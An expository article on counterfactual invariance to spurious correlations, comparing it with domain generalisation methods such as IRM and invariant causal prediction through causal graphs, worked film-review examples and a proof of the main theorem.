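# Counterfactual invariance to spurious correlations for prediction under distribution shift

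## What counterfactual invariance asks of a predictor

Counterfactual invariance requires that a predictive model's output would have been the same if a given property of its input had been different and nothing else had changed. The property might be the genre of a film under review or the background of a photograph. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gave the requirement its present form using causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from associations. Models often do well on data like their training set and badly on anything else, and one common reason is that they rely on properties with no lasting connection to the answer. Removing that reliance can raise accuracy in a new setting, but it can also lower it, because the model loses any useful information that came with the property.

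### Training error and spurious correlation

Developers train most predictors by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They choose a loss function $\ell$, which scores a prediction against the true label, and search for the predictor $f$ with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the label and $P$ for the distribution that the training examples come from. The average is then an estimate of the risk

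$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

The usual check on a predictor is a test set drawn at random from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains that a good score on this test supports a claim about average performance on future data from $P$. The score doesn't support claims about data from other sources, which most models in use eventually encounter, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a shop adds a product line. A difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use is called distribution shift.

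Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the danger with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a real example of this failure, in which a commercial image classifier's five most confident labels for a photograph of cows by the sea include "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no cow. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) report in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* that reliance on the background is still a common failure of ERM.

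Careful training can also produce such a model. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. The ink improved predictions on the training distribution, perhaps because the doctors knew things that the image did not show, so any predictor with the lowest possible risk there would have to use it. In the clinic, the classifier is meant to help the doctor reach a judgement, before anyone has drawn any ink.

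Researchers define a spurious correlation in two slightly different ways. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this idea by splitting the input into core features, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and spurious features, whose distribution given the label changes. Veitch and colleagues instead define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on an aspect of the input, the spurious attribute $Z$, that the analyst thinks should not matter.

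### Stress tests

To test whether a model depends on $Z$, we can change $Z$ in an input and see whether the output changes. For a sentiment classifier, Veitch and colleagues replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food", which should not change the predicted sentiment. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation and describe two other stress tests. A stratified evaluation compares performance across subgroups of a test set, and a shifted evaluation measures performance on data from a deliberately different distribution. Only the contrastive evaluation is done on individual examples, and it needs no labels when the edit should leave the answer unchanged.

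*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced software for writing such tests in bulk. One test changed place names in tweets addressed to airlines (San Jose became Denver, for instance) and ran the tweets through five sentiment models, three of them commercial. The models failed in between 6.4% and 20.8% of cases. The two research models failed 7.6% and 6.4% of the time, despite accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard benchmark.

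However, an edit to a text rarely changes only one thing. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The model's answers therefore vary across the gender-swapped pairs, but this does not show that gender is the reason, since an inconsequential rewording has nearly the same effect. A find-and-replace edit only approximates the text that would have existed if the patient's gender had been different.

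### Interventions, counterfactuals and the definition

Causal inference gives "the text that would have existed" an exact meaning. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. Behind the graph stands a structural causal model, a list of equations with one for each variable:

$$X_j := f_j(\mathrm{Pa}(X_j), N_j).$$

$\mathrm{Pa}(X_j)$ denotes the direct causes of $X_j$, and the noise term $N_j$ represents everything else that affects it. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant, which differs from observing the variable at that value. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, the barometer reading on an espresso machine's boiler is good evidence of the pressure, but breaking the barometer and forcing it to zero does not change the pressure.

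A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. To compute one, the analyst infers the noise terms from that case, sets the attribute $Z$ to its new value, and reruns the equations with the same noise terms. For a film review, the noise terms cover the writer's mood, vocabulary, habits and whatever else went into the text. Holding these fixed and changing only the genre yields the review that the same person would have written. $X(z)$ denotes the input that would have occurred had $Z$ been $z$. Two versions $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ of one example form a counterfactual pair.

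Veitch and colleagues call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{almost surely, for all values } z \text{ and } z'.$$

"Almost surely" means that any exceptions have probability zero.

The condition restricts only the predictor, so the prediction must stay the same when $Z$ changes, even if the true label changes. A predictor can satisfy the condition without being accurate, for example by giving every review three stars.

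Counterfactual invariance also applies to each example separately, which makes it stricter than a condition on averages. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, illustrate the difference with two fair coins, $Z$ and $U$. Let the output be 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. The output is 1 half the time whether $Z$ is forced to 0 or to 1, so the output distribution is the same and the predictor would pass a test on averages. But with $U$ fixed, changing $Z$ always flips the output, so the predictor violates counterfactual invariance in every case. Fawkes and Evans also show that the definition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, a criterion from 2017 for attributes such as sex and race.

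The practical difficulty is that each review exists in only one version, so no dataset contains both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ unless somebody constructs the missing version.

### Two causal graphs

How much a predictor loses by ignoring $Z$ depends on how $Z$, $X$ and $Y$ are connected. Veitch and colleagues consider two possible structures for these connections.

In causal-direction prediction, the input causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful, so the text $X$ influences the number of helpful votes $Y$. The spurious attribute is the review's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the predicted helpfulness, and an analyst may think it should not.

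In anti-causal prediction, the label causes the input. For example, a reviewer chooses a star rating $Y$ and then writes a text $X$ that reflects it. The spurious attribute in this example is the film's genre. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the predicted rating.

In both structures, the input has three parts, which differ in their causal links with $Y$ and $Z$. The table illustrates each part.

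| Part of the input | Helpful votes, with sentiment as $Z$ | Star rating, with genre as $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected part, $X_Z^{\perp}$: $Z$ has no influence on it | The topic of the review, which may influence votes | General praise or complaint, which follows from the rating |
| Part with no causal link to the label, $X_Y^{\perp}$ | Cheerful or gloomy phrasing that voters disregard | Plot words such as "haunted house" |
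| Part tied to both, $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ | Length and detail, if enthusiasts write more and voters like detail | The name of an actor who makes good comedies and bad films of other kinds |

There is no need to find or name these parts in the text, because only their causal relations to $Y$ and $Z$ matter. Listing every topic, tone and quality of style that might be relevant would be impractical. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for any $Z$ with discrete values, a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends on the unaffected part alone. An invariant predictor of helpfulness therefore cannot use the length of a review if sentiment influences length, even if longer reviews are more helpful on every website.

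Counterfactual invariance can be very restrictive. Fawkes and Evans show that if $Z$ influences every variable in the input, then in almost all causal models with discrete variables the only invariant predictors are constants. The two graphs are also simpler than many real problems. For example, they leave out any common cause of $Z$ and the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect. When there is such a cause, the training method of Veitch and colleagues discards more information than necessary.

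It is not always clear which graph applies. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, observes that many language tasks fit either. The writer may have had the label in mind, so that the label caused the text, or an annotator may have read the text and then chosen the label. Arjovsky and colleagues present the same dispute about images in a dialogue between two students. One cites the view that a handwritten digit is an effect of the number the writer was thinking of. The other replies that most image labels come from people who looked at the pixels, so the image causes the label. Neither disputes that this reply doesn't apply to an X-ray labeled with a biopsy result, since nobody derives the biopsy result from the X-ray. The choice of graph matters because the two graphs imply different statistical conditions for training.

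### Confounding and selection

A predictor often relies on $X_Y^{\perp}$, the part of the input with no causal link to the label $Y$, because that part carries information about $Z$, which helps to predict $Y$ in the training data. Two mechanisms can make $Z$ predictive of $Y$ without either causing the other.

Under confounding, $Y$ and $Z$ share a cause. Suppose book reviewers are more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers are more likely than clothing buyers to click "helpful". The type of product then affects both a review's sentiment and its votes, so positive reviews get more votes even if no voter cares about sentiment. Similarly, if fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to everything than horror fans do, genre and rating are correlated.

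Under selection, the association comes from how examples enter the dataset. Suppose the training data include only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies reach that number, but only excellent horror films do. Horror is then associated with high ratings in the sample, even if it isn't among films in general.

Both mechanisms can differ between environments even when the causal structure stays the same. Books may be rare in the training data but common in deployment, and a model trained on films with many reviews may have to rate all films. Such associations are therefore unreliable for prediction.

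$Y$ and $Z$ can also be connected through $X_{Y\wedge Z}$, as when enthusiasm leads to detail and detail to votes. That connection runs along causal arrows and may be worth keeping. Veitch and colleagues therefore single out the case in which it plays no role. The association is purely spurious if

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z,$$

that is, if somebody who already knows $Z$ and the unaffected part of the input learns nothing more about the label from the rest. With helpful votes this fails as soon as detail matters to voters, because two reviews with the same topic and the same sentiment can still differ in detail.

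### A numerical example

A small anti-causal example illustrates the trade-off. The label $Y$ is a film rating, either good (1) or bad (0), and half of all reviews give a good rating. The features are the review's wording $C$, which is favourable (1) or unfavourable (0), and the film's genre $Z$, which is comedy (1) or horror (0). Each feature matches $Y$ at the same rate for good ratings as for bad ones.

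| | Training reviews | Test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good ratings | 50% | 50% |
| Wording $C$ agrees with $Y$ | 75% | 75% |
| Genre $Z$ agrees with $Y$ | 90% | 10% |
| $C$ and $Z$, given $Y$ | independent | independent |

A selection rule alone can produce these figures from a large pool of reviews in which genre and rating are unrelated. The training site keeps reviews of good comedies and bad horror films nine times as often as reviews of bad comedies and good horror films, and the test site does the reverse.

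The text reveals the genre, so the input is $X = (C, Z)$, where $Z$ is the genre and $C$ is the wording, which the genre does not affect. The counterfactual input is $X(z) = (C, z)$. Invariance therefore requires $f(C, 0) = f(C, 1)$, which means the prediction can depend on the wording in any way but cannot depend on the genre. The numbers are close to those of Colored MNIST, a test problem that Arjovsky and colleagues made from images of handwritten digits. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, while its colour agrees in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the batch, and in 10% of test images.

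### Who decides what is spurious

The training column of that table gives no reason to suspect genre rather than wording. Both predict the rating, and the only difference is that genre predicts it better. An analyst who distrusts genre must be relying on knowledge from outside the data, such as how the site chose its reviews.

Eisenstein uses restaurant reviews to argue that, in general, the correlation between a word and a label is a poor guide to whether the label depends on that word. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" correlates with positive sentiment, as "amazing" does. But changing "pizza" to "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. A word can also affect sentiment without correlating with it. If half the sentences of each sentiment in a collection contain a negation, "isn't" and "delicious"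 may both be uncorrelated with sentiment, although changing either word can reverse a sentence's sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

More data can help if it comes from several sources and the suspect association varies between them, as colour does between the two training batches of Colored MNIST. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that without such variation, the invariant part of the input can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. Variation can only show which associations are unstable, so the analyst still has to decide which ones are acceptable. Veitch and colleagues let that decision depend on the use, and say that predicting sentiment from genre, their own example, may or may not be reasonable. A site that will only ever rate films chosen by its present rule loses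 accuracy by ignoring genre, but a company that wants to sell the same model to other sites has good reason to ignore it.

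## How the requirement differs from domain generalisation

A company that collects reviews from several film sites could use the differences between the sites directly, without naming genre or any other attribute as spurious. Domain generalisation takes this approach. It learns from one or more training environments a predictor that should work in an unseen one. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a website or a hospital. Writing $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as minimising

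$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains the training environments and all the others in which the predictor may have to work. The training data cover only a few of these, so every method has to assume that something stays constant across all of them. In each case that something is a statistical property of whole environments, whereas counterfactual invariance compares two versions of one example.

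### What each family holds constant

Most of these methods work with a representation $\phi(X)$, the features that a model computes from the input before it makes a prediction.

Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, searches for a set of input variables $X_S$ such that $P(Y \mid X_S)$ is the same in every environment. For each candidate set, the analyst fits a regression in each environment and checks whether the errors have the same distribution in all of them. The method suits tables of named variables better than pixels. The number of candidate sets doubles with each added variable.

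Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, replaces the search with training. It looks for a representation on which one final classifier $w$ is optimal in every environment at once. With squared error or cross-entropy, the usual losses for regression and classification, this means that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \phi(X)]$ is the same function in every environment. The practical version treats $\phi(X)$ as the prediction itself and solves

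$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \phi) \right\|^2 .$$

The second term measures whether multiplying the prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the error in environment $e$. If it would, the prediction is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive.

Distribution matching makes features similarly distributed across environments. One version equalises $P(\phi(X))$, so the features carry no information about which environment an example came from. The other equalises $P(\phi(X) \mid Y)$, which lets the overall feature distribution differ between environments if the label frequencies differ.

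Robust optimisation minimises the largest loss, $\min_f \max_g R^g(f)$, without placing any condition on the features. The index $g$ can range over environments or, in group robust optimisation, over groups within the data. These groups are typically the combinations of label and spurious attribute, such as good horror films.

The film example from the previous section shows how much these choices matter. Suppose there are two training sites, A and B. At both, half the ratings are good and the wording agrees with the rating in 75% of reviews. Genre agrees with the rating in 90% of reviews at site A and 80% at site B. One candidate model uses only the wording, and the other uses only the genre.

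| Quantity | Wording (A, B) | Genre (A, B) | Which model the method favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(Y=1 \mid \phi=1)$ | 75%, 75% | 90%, 80% | Wording |
| $P(\phi=1)$ | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | Either, so genre wins on accuracy |
| $P(\phi=1 \mid Y=1)$ | 75%, 75% | 90%, 80% | Wording |
| Lowest accuracy at any site | 75% | 80% | Genre |
| Lowest accuracy over rating-genre groups | 75% | 0% | Wording |

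Training for the highest accuracy at the worst training site favours a rule based on genre, whose lowest accuracy across those sites is 80%, over a rule that ignores genre and scores 75%. The genre rule then scores only 10% at a new site where genre agrees with the rating 10% of the time. Training for the worst group, with the same reviews grouped by rating and genre, reverses the choice because the genre rule gets every good horror film wrong. However, this grouping requires a record of each film's genre, which counterfactual invariance also needs.

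IRM and invariant causal prediction can give different results, although both concern the label given the features. Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A least-squares regression on both inputs gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, while a regression on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. IRM can therefore keep $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction rejects $X_1$ because the regression errors have a larger variance in the second environment, and matching $P(\phi(X))$ rejects it because the variance of $X_1$ is also larger there. Worst-environment training keeps $X_2$, since it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training risks. The resulting predictor works for noise levels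 between the two training values but can fail far outside them.

### Labels, environments and shifts

| Method | Held constant | Level | Label needed | Training environments | Shifts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual invariance | $f(X(z))$ for all $z$ | Example | $Z$, or counterfactual pairs | One | Changes in confounding or selection between $Y$ and $Z$ |
| Invariant causal prediction | $P(Y \mid X_S)$ | Environment | Environment | Two or more | Changes to the inputs, but not to how $Y$ arises |
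| IRM | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \phi(X)]$ | Environment | Environment | Two or more | The same, plus limited changes in the noise of $Y$ |
| Marginal matching | $P(\phi(X))$ | Environment | Environment | Two or more | Changes that leave the distribution of the useful features alone |
| Conditional matching | $P(\phi(X) \mid Y)$ | Environment | Environment and $Y$ | Two or more | Changes that leave that distribution alone for each label |
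| Robust optimisation | Nothing; minimises the largest loss | Environment or group | Environment, or $Y$ and $Z$ | Two or more, or one with groups | Mixtures of the training environments or groups |

Domain generalisation can require many more than two environments. For linear models with $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, the theory of IRM needs about $d - r + d/r$ environments, which is 100 for 100 inputs and rank 10. In experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues often found that two were enough. The environments also have to differ in the right way. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them gives no information about stability. Splitting the data on an arbitrary variable produces different environments, but it can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relationship.

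Counterfactual invariance can keep features that IRM would have to discard because it guards against a narrower set of changes, as the last column of the table shows. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ of Arjovsky and colleagues includes almost any change to the inputs, and the only predictor that is optimal across all of it uses just the direct causes of $Y$. In an anti-causal problem the input contains no causes of $Y$, so such a predictor is useless, as Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*. Wording is an effect of the rating, and it satisfies the IRM condition at sites A and B only because reviewers express themselves in the same way at both. Counterfactual invariance to genre guards only against changes in the association between genre and rating, and wording stays usable under all of them.

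The choice between the two formulations depends largely on what the analyst knows. An analyst who can name the spurious attribute and has data on it can train for counterfactual invariance on a single source. If nobody can name the attribute, but there is good reason to think that the differences between sources are irrelevant, environment labels are informative. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, give the example of two similar microscopes, whose quirks should not affect a conclusion about the specimen. They also note that methods built on environment labels often do worse than ERM on modern benchmarks. Without either kind of knowledge, the problem is probably hopeless, because nobody can tell from the training data alone which features are spurious.

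### Why $Z$ is not a domain label

The formulations differ, even though the same software could treat comedies and horror films as two environments, or the website as the spurious attribute. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) develops a training penalty that makes $\phi(X)$ independent of $Z$ given $Y$, and lists applications where $Z$ is the hospital that supplied the data and others where $Z$ is an unwanted attribute.

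Veitch and colleagues argue that this reading of $Z$ is inappropriate in their setting, where the training data come from a single domain that contains every value of $Z$. In their example, $Z$ is a review's score and the environment $E$ is the website it came from. A model that predicts the quality of a review should give the same output if the score had been different, but there is no reason to expect this if the review had come from another website.

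Yet the two variables can lead to the same independence condition. Take the anti-causal graph for film ratings, and let the type of fan, $U$, affect both the rating $Y$ and the genre $Z$. Each website attracts its own mix of fans, so $E$ affects $U$. The unaffected part of the input, $X_Z^{\perp}$, depends on the rating but not on the genre. For somebody who already knows the rating, neither the genre nor the website adds any information about $X_Z^{\perp}$:

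$$X_Z^{\perp} \perp Z \mid Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad X_Z^{\perp} \perp E \mid Y.$$

Veitch and colleagues call this match "essentially a coincidence". Changing the genre leaves $X_Z^{\perp}$ as it was, but changing the website brings in a different kind of fan, who may give a higher rating and therefore write more praise. The praise is part of $X_Z^{\perp}$, so a predictor that is invariant to genre will change its output, as it should, because the rating has changed too.

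### Passing one test and failing the other

The genre model at sites A and B satisfies an environment condition but fails counterfactual invariance. Half of its predictions at each site are "good", as are half at a site where the association between genre and rating reverses, so $P(\phi(X))$ is constant. Yet changing the genre of any film flips the prediction. If genre agreed with the rating 90% of the time at both training sites, the model would also satisfy the conditions on $P(Y \mid \phi(X))$ and $P(\phi(X) \mid Y)$.

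The wording model illustrates the reverse case. It is counterfactually invariant to genre, but it fails the IRM condition if we add a site D where 80% of ratings are good. Wording still agrees with the rating 75% of the time, but the probability of a good rating rises from 75% to 92% given favourable wording, and from 25% to 57% given unfavourable wording. The best classifier therefore follows the wording at site A but always predicts "good" at site D, so no single classifier is optimal at both. The model also fails marginal matching, because the share of favourable wording rises from 50% to 65%, and only $P(\phi(X) \mid Y)$ stays the same.

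### Which environment condition fits which graph

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, turned this kind of comparison into a general result. They assume that some unobserved $Z$ influences the input but not the label, and that an unobserved $U$ causes both $Z$ and $Y$. Environments differ only in the distribution of $U$:

$$P_e(X,Y) = \int P_0(X,Y,Z \mid U)\, P_e(U)\, dZ\, dU .$$

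Three types of causal graph are compatible with this description, and a counterfactually invariant representation satisfies a different condition in each.

In anti-causal problems, $P(\phi(X) \mid Y)$ is constant. Wang and Veitch's example is a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The disease affects the image, as do room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. If staff tend to leave the light on for patients who see poorly, lighting becomes associated with disease, and the strength of the association can vary between clinics.

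In "confounded-outcome" problems, the input causes a label that also depends on $U$, and $P(\phi(X))$ is constant across environments. The example is again helpfulness votes, with each product type as an environment.

In "confounded-descendant" problems, the input mixes causes and effects of the label, as when a hospital predicts disease from a large set of medical tests. The part of the input that $Z$ does not affect consists of the direct causes of $Y$, and $P(Y \mid \phi(X))$ is constant. Invariant causal prediction and IRM were designed for this case.

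Each condition is weaker than counterfactual invariance, so a representation can satisfy it and still depend on $Z$. Enforcing the wrong condition is worse, because that condition contradicts counterfactual invariance and can increase the dependence on $Z$. For instance, matching $P(\phi(X))$ between sites A and D would rule out the wording model. To use wording, a model would then also have to use genre to offset the difference in ratings.

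IRM needs a correction in anti-causal problems, because usually no representation satisfies it when label frequencies differ between environments. Wang and Veitch multiply each example's loss by $P_0(Y)/P_e(Y)$, where $P_0$ is a fixed reference distribution for the label. If the reference gives both labels equal frequency, good ratings at site D get a weight of 0.625 and bad ratings 2.5, and favourable wording again means a good rating 75% of the time. People who use IRM routinely balance their labels, often without documenting it. According to Wang and Veitch, balancing changes the assumed causal structure and is not a harmless optimisation trick. Colored MNIST, the standard demonstration of IRM, is anti-causal, and in a simplified version IRM fails once the label frequencies differ between environments. Confounded-outcome problems have no comparable correction without further assumptions,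 because $U$ can make the relationship between $X$ and $Y$ different in every environment.

### Methods between the two formulations

Some methods seek robustness to new domains by comparing individual examples. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, assume that nobody has recorded the domain but that some images show the same object under different conditions. An identifier, ID, records which images belong together, for example because they show the same person. Training then minimises

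$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\ell(Y, f(X))\right] + \lambda\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(f(X) \mid Y, \mathrm{ID})\right],$$

where the second term is the variance of the prediction among images with the same label and the same ID. Two photographs of one person wearing glasses are roughly a counterfactual pair for whatever changed between them, such as brightness or posture, and the analyst doesn't have to name it. In a simulation with 20,000 training points, only 500 of which added a second view of an object, the penalty cut the error on shifted data from about 51% to almost zero.

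The penalty can only protect against changes that occur within the groups. If each person's photographs all have the same background, it doesn't protect against changes in background. A larger weight $\lambda$ protects against larger shifts but reduces accuracy if the distribution never changes. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest raising $\lambda$ until the loss on validation data starts to increase considerably.

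Jiang and Veitch aim for counterfactual invariance itself, using environment labels in place of $Z$. They consider anti-causal problems in which $Z$ is unobserved and only the distribution of the confounder varies. Their model has a stable part $g$ and a changeable part $h$, and the predictor for environment $e$ is

$$f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X),$$

where only the linear map $M^e$ differs between environments. If $g$ uses only the unaffected part of the input and $h$ only the rest, then $g(X) \perp h(X) \mid Y$, provided the unaffected part does not influence the rest. Both sides of this condition are outputs of the model, so training can encourage it without any record of $Z$. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and nothing guarantees that training finds the right split. It also depends on varied environments. When the training images were paintings, cartoons and photographs and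 the test images were sketches, the method did worse than ERM, perhaps because all the training domains had colour and the sketches had none.

The changeable part is there because even the best invariant predictor is usually not the best predictor for a given environment. In Jiang and Veitch's simulation, the stable feature predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. The unstable feature agrees with the label 95% and 70% of the time in the training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A feature that is wrong 90% of the time is still very informative, because its predictions can be reversed. The invariant predictor reached 75% accuracy in the test environment, while the model adjusted on ten labelled test examples reached 89%. Invariance is therefore the better choice when no labels from the new environment are available, but it can be a poor final choice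 when there are even a few.

### When the label's own mechanism changes

All the methods so far restrict how the label can change. Invariant causal prediction, for example, rules out any change in how $Y$ arises from its causes. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow such changes and use unlabelled inputs from the test environment to recover the new relationship. They look for features $X_S$ for which

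$$P(Y^e = y \mid X_S^e = x) = \rho_y\big(x, \psi^e(x)\big).$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment, so labelled training data are enough to learn it. The function $\psi^e$ varies between environments but does not involve the label, so unlabelled test inputs are enough to learn it.

For two classes, the construction needs one effect of the label that arises in the same way everywhere. Call it $X_2$, and let its average be $g_1(x)$ in class 1 and $g_2(x)$ in class 2, given another feature $X_1 = x$. In the test environment $t$, the average of $X_2$ over both classes is a mixture of these two numbers, and the mixing proportion is the unknown probability. Solving for it gives

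$$P(Y^t = 1 \mid X_1^t = x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_2^t \mid X_1^t = x] - g_2(x)}{g_1(x) - g_2(x)} .$$

Suppose that in every hospital, sixty-year-olds with a certain disease have an average temperature of 39 °C, and those without it average 37 °C. If the sixty-year-olds at a new hospital average 37.5 °C, a quarter of them have the disease. We can calculate this without any diagnoses from the new hospital, even if the link between age and disease there is completely different from the one in the training data.

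With $L$ classes, the method needs $L-1$ such effects, and their averages must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a unique solution. If there are fewer effects, the analyst can assume a logistic model for the class probabilities. To find suitable features, the algorithm tries combinations of $X_S$ and candidate effects. It scores each combination by its estimated test error, plus a penalty if the average errors in predicting the effects differ between training environments. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so large problems need a partial search.

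The method averaged about 95% accuracy in simulations with two classes, one stable effect and a sharp change in the label's mechanism, while an ordinary neural network averaged about 45%. It also beat the other methods at classifying the brightness of a lamp in data from a laboratory light tunnel.

This approach has no single fixed predictor, so the same input can receive different predictions in two environments. It also needs a batch of test inputs before it can make any predictions. Those predictions can be wrong if an effect assumed to be stable is not. For example, if the new hospital's thermometers read half a degree high, an average of 37.5 °C could mean that none of the sixty-year-olds is ill. The final classifier also uses only the averages of the stable effects. If age is the only other feature, every sixty-year-old at the new hospital gets the same prediction, including those with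 a fever.

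## When an invariant predictor should generalise better in theory

Counterfactual invariance needs only one training environment and no data from the new setting, so any guarantee about accuracy there depends on assumptions about how the new data will differ from the training data. The main guarantee covers very little beyond changes in how often each label occurs with each value of the spurious attribute.

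### Causally compatible domains

Veitch and colleagues call two distributions $P$ and $Q$ causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same label frequencies, $P(Y) = Q(Y)$, and differ only in confounding or selection. Formally,

$$P(X,Y,Z) = \int P_0(X,Y,Z \mid u, S=1)\, d\tilde{P}(u), \qquad Q(X,Y,Z) = \int P_0(X,Y,Z \mid u, \tilde{S}=1)\, d\tilde{Q}(u).$$

$P_0$ is the process that generates examples in both domains. The confounder $U$ has distribution $\tilde{P}$ in the first domain and $\tilde{Q}$ in the second. $S=1$ means that an example passed the first domain's sampling rule, and $\tilde{S}=1$ means that it passed the second's.

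The training and test sites in the film example are causally compatible. Both draw on the same pool of reviews, half of the ratings at each site are good, and the sites differ only in their rule for keeping reviews.

The condition on label frequencies is there because changing them alters a predictor's average loss even when no spurious correlation is involved. For example, a classifier that correctly labels 90% of good films and 60% of bad ones has an accuracy of 75% when half the films are good and 84% when 80% are good.

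For anti-causal problems there is a simpler way to write the same family of domains. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, describe each domain $e$ as

$$P_e(X,Y,Z) = P(Y)\, P_e(Z \mid Y)\, P(X \mid Y,Z),$$

where only the middle factor changes. One of their examples is a director's name, which goes with positive reviews in periods when people like the director's films. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, use the same family for clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style becomes associated with a diagnosis, and another hospital may assign its patients differently.

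We can also use this form to check a planned deployment. An invariant predictor suits the shift if diagnoses will be as common as before and a given caregiver will still describe a given condition in the same way.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let $f^*$ be the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk, measured by squared error or cross-entropy. Veitch and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 4.2, that $f^*$ also has the lowest risk of all invariant predictors in every causally compatible domain, provided that one of these sets of conditions holds:

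1. The problem is anti-causal.
2. The problem is causal-direction, there may be selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
3. The problem is causal-direction, there may be confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the unaffected part of the input has an additive effect on the label.

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other. It does not establish whether $f^*$ does better than an ordinary classifier in the new domain, which depends on how much the association changes.

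The anti-causal case has a short proof. An invariant predictor depends only on the unaffected part of the input, so we can write $f(X) = h(X_Z^{\perp})$. In the anti-causal graph, $X_Z^{\perp}$ is connected to the confounder and to the sampling rule only through the label. For somebody who already knows a film's rating, the amount of praise in the review gives no further information about what kind of fan wrote it or whether the site kept it. The distribution of $X_Z^{\perp}$ given the label is therefore the same in both domains:

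$$P(X_Z^{\perp} \mid Y) = P_0(X_Z^{\perp} \mid Y) = Q(X_Z^{\perp} \mid Y).$$

Compatible domains also have the same label frequencies. Multiplying the two gives the same joint distribution, $P(X_Z^{\perp}, Y) = Q(X_Z^{\perp}, Y)$, and the risk of $f$ depends on nothing else:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(h(X_Z^{\perp}), Y)] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h(X_Z^{\perp}), Y)].$$

Every invariant predictor therefore has the same risk in both domains, so the best one in training is also the best in the new domain.

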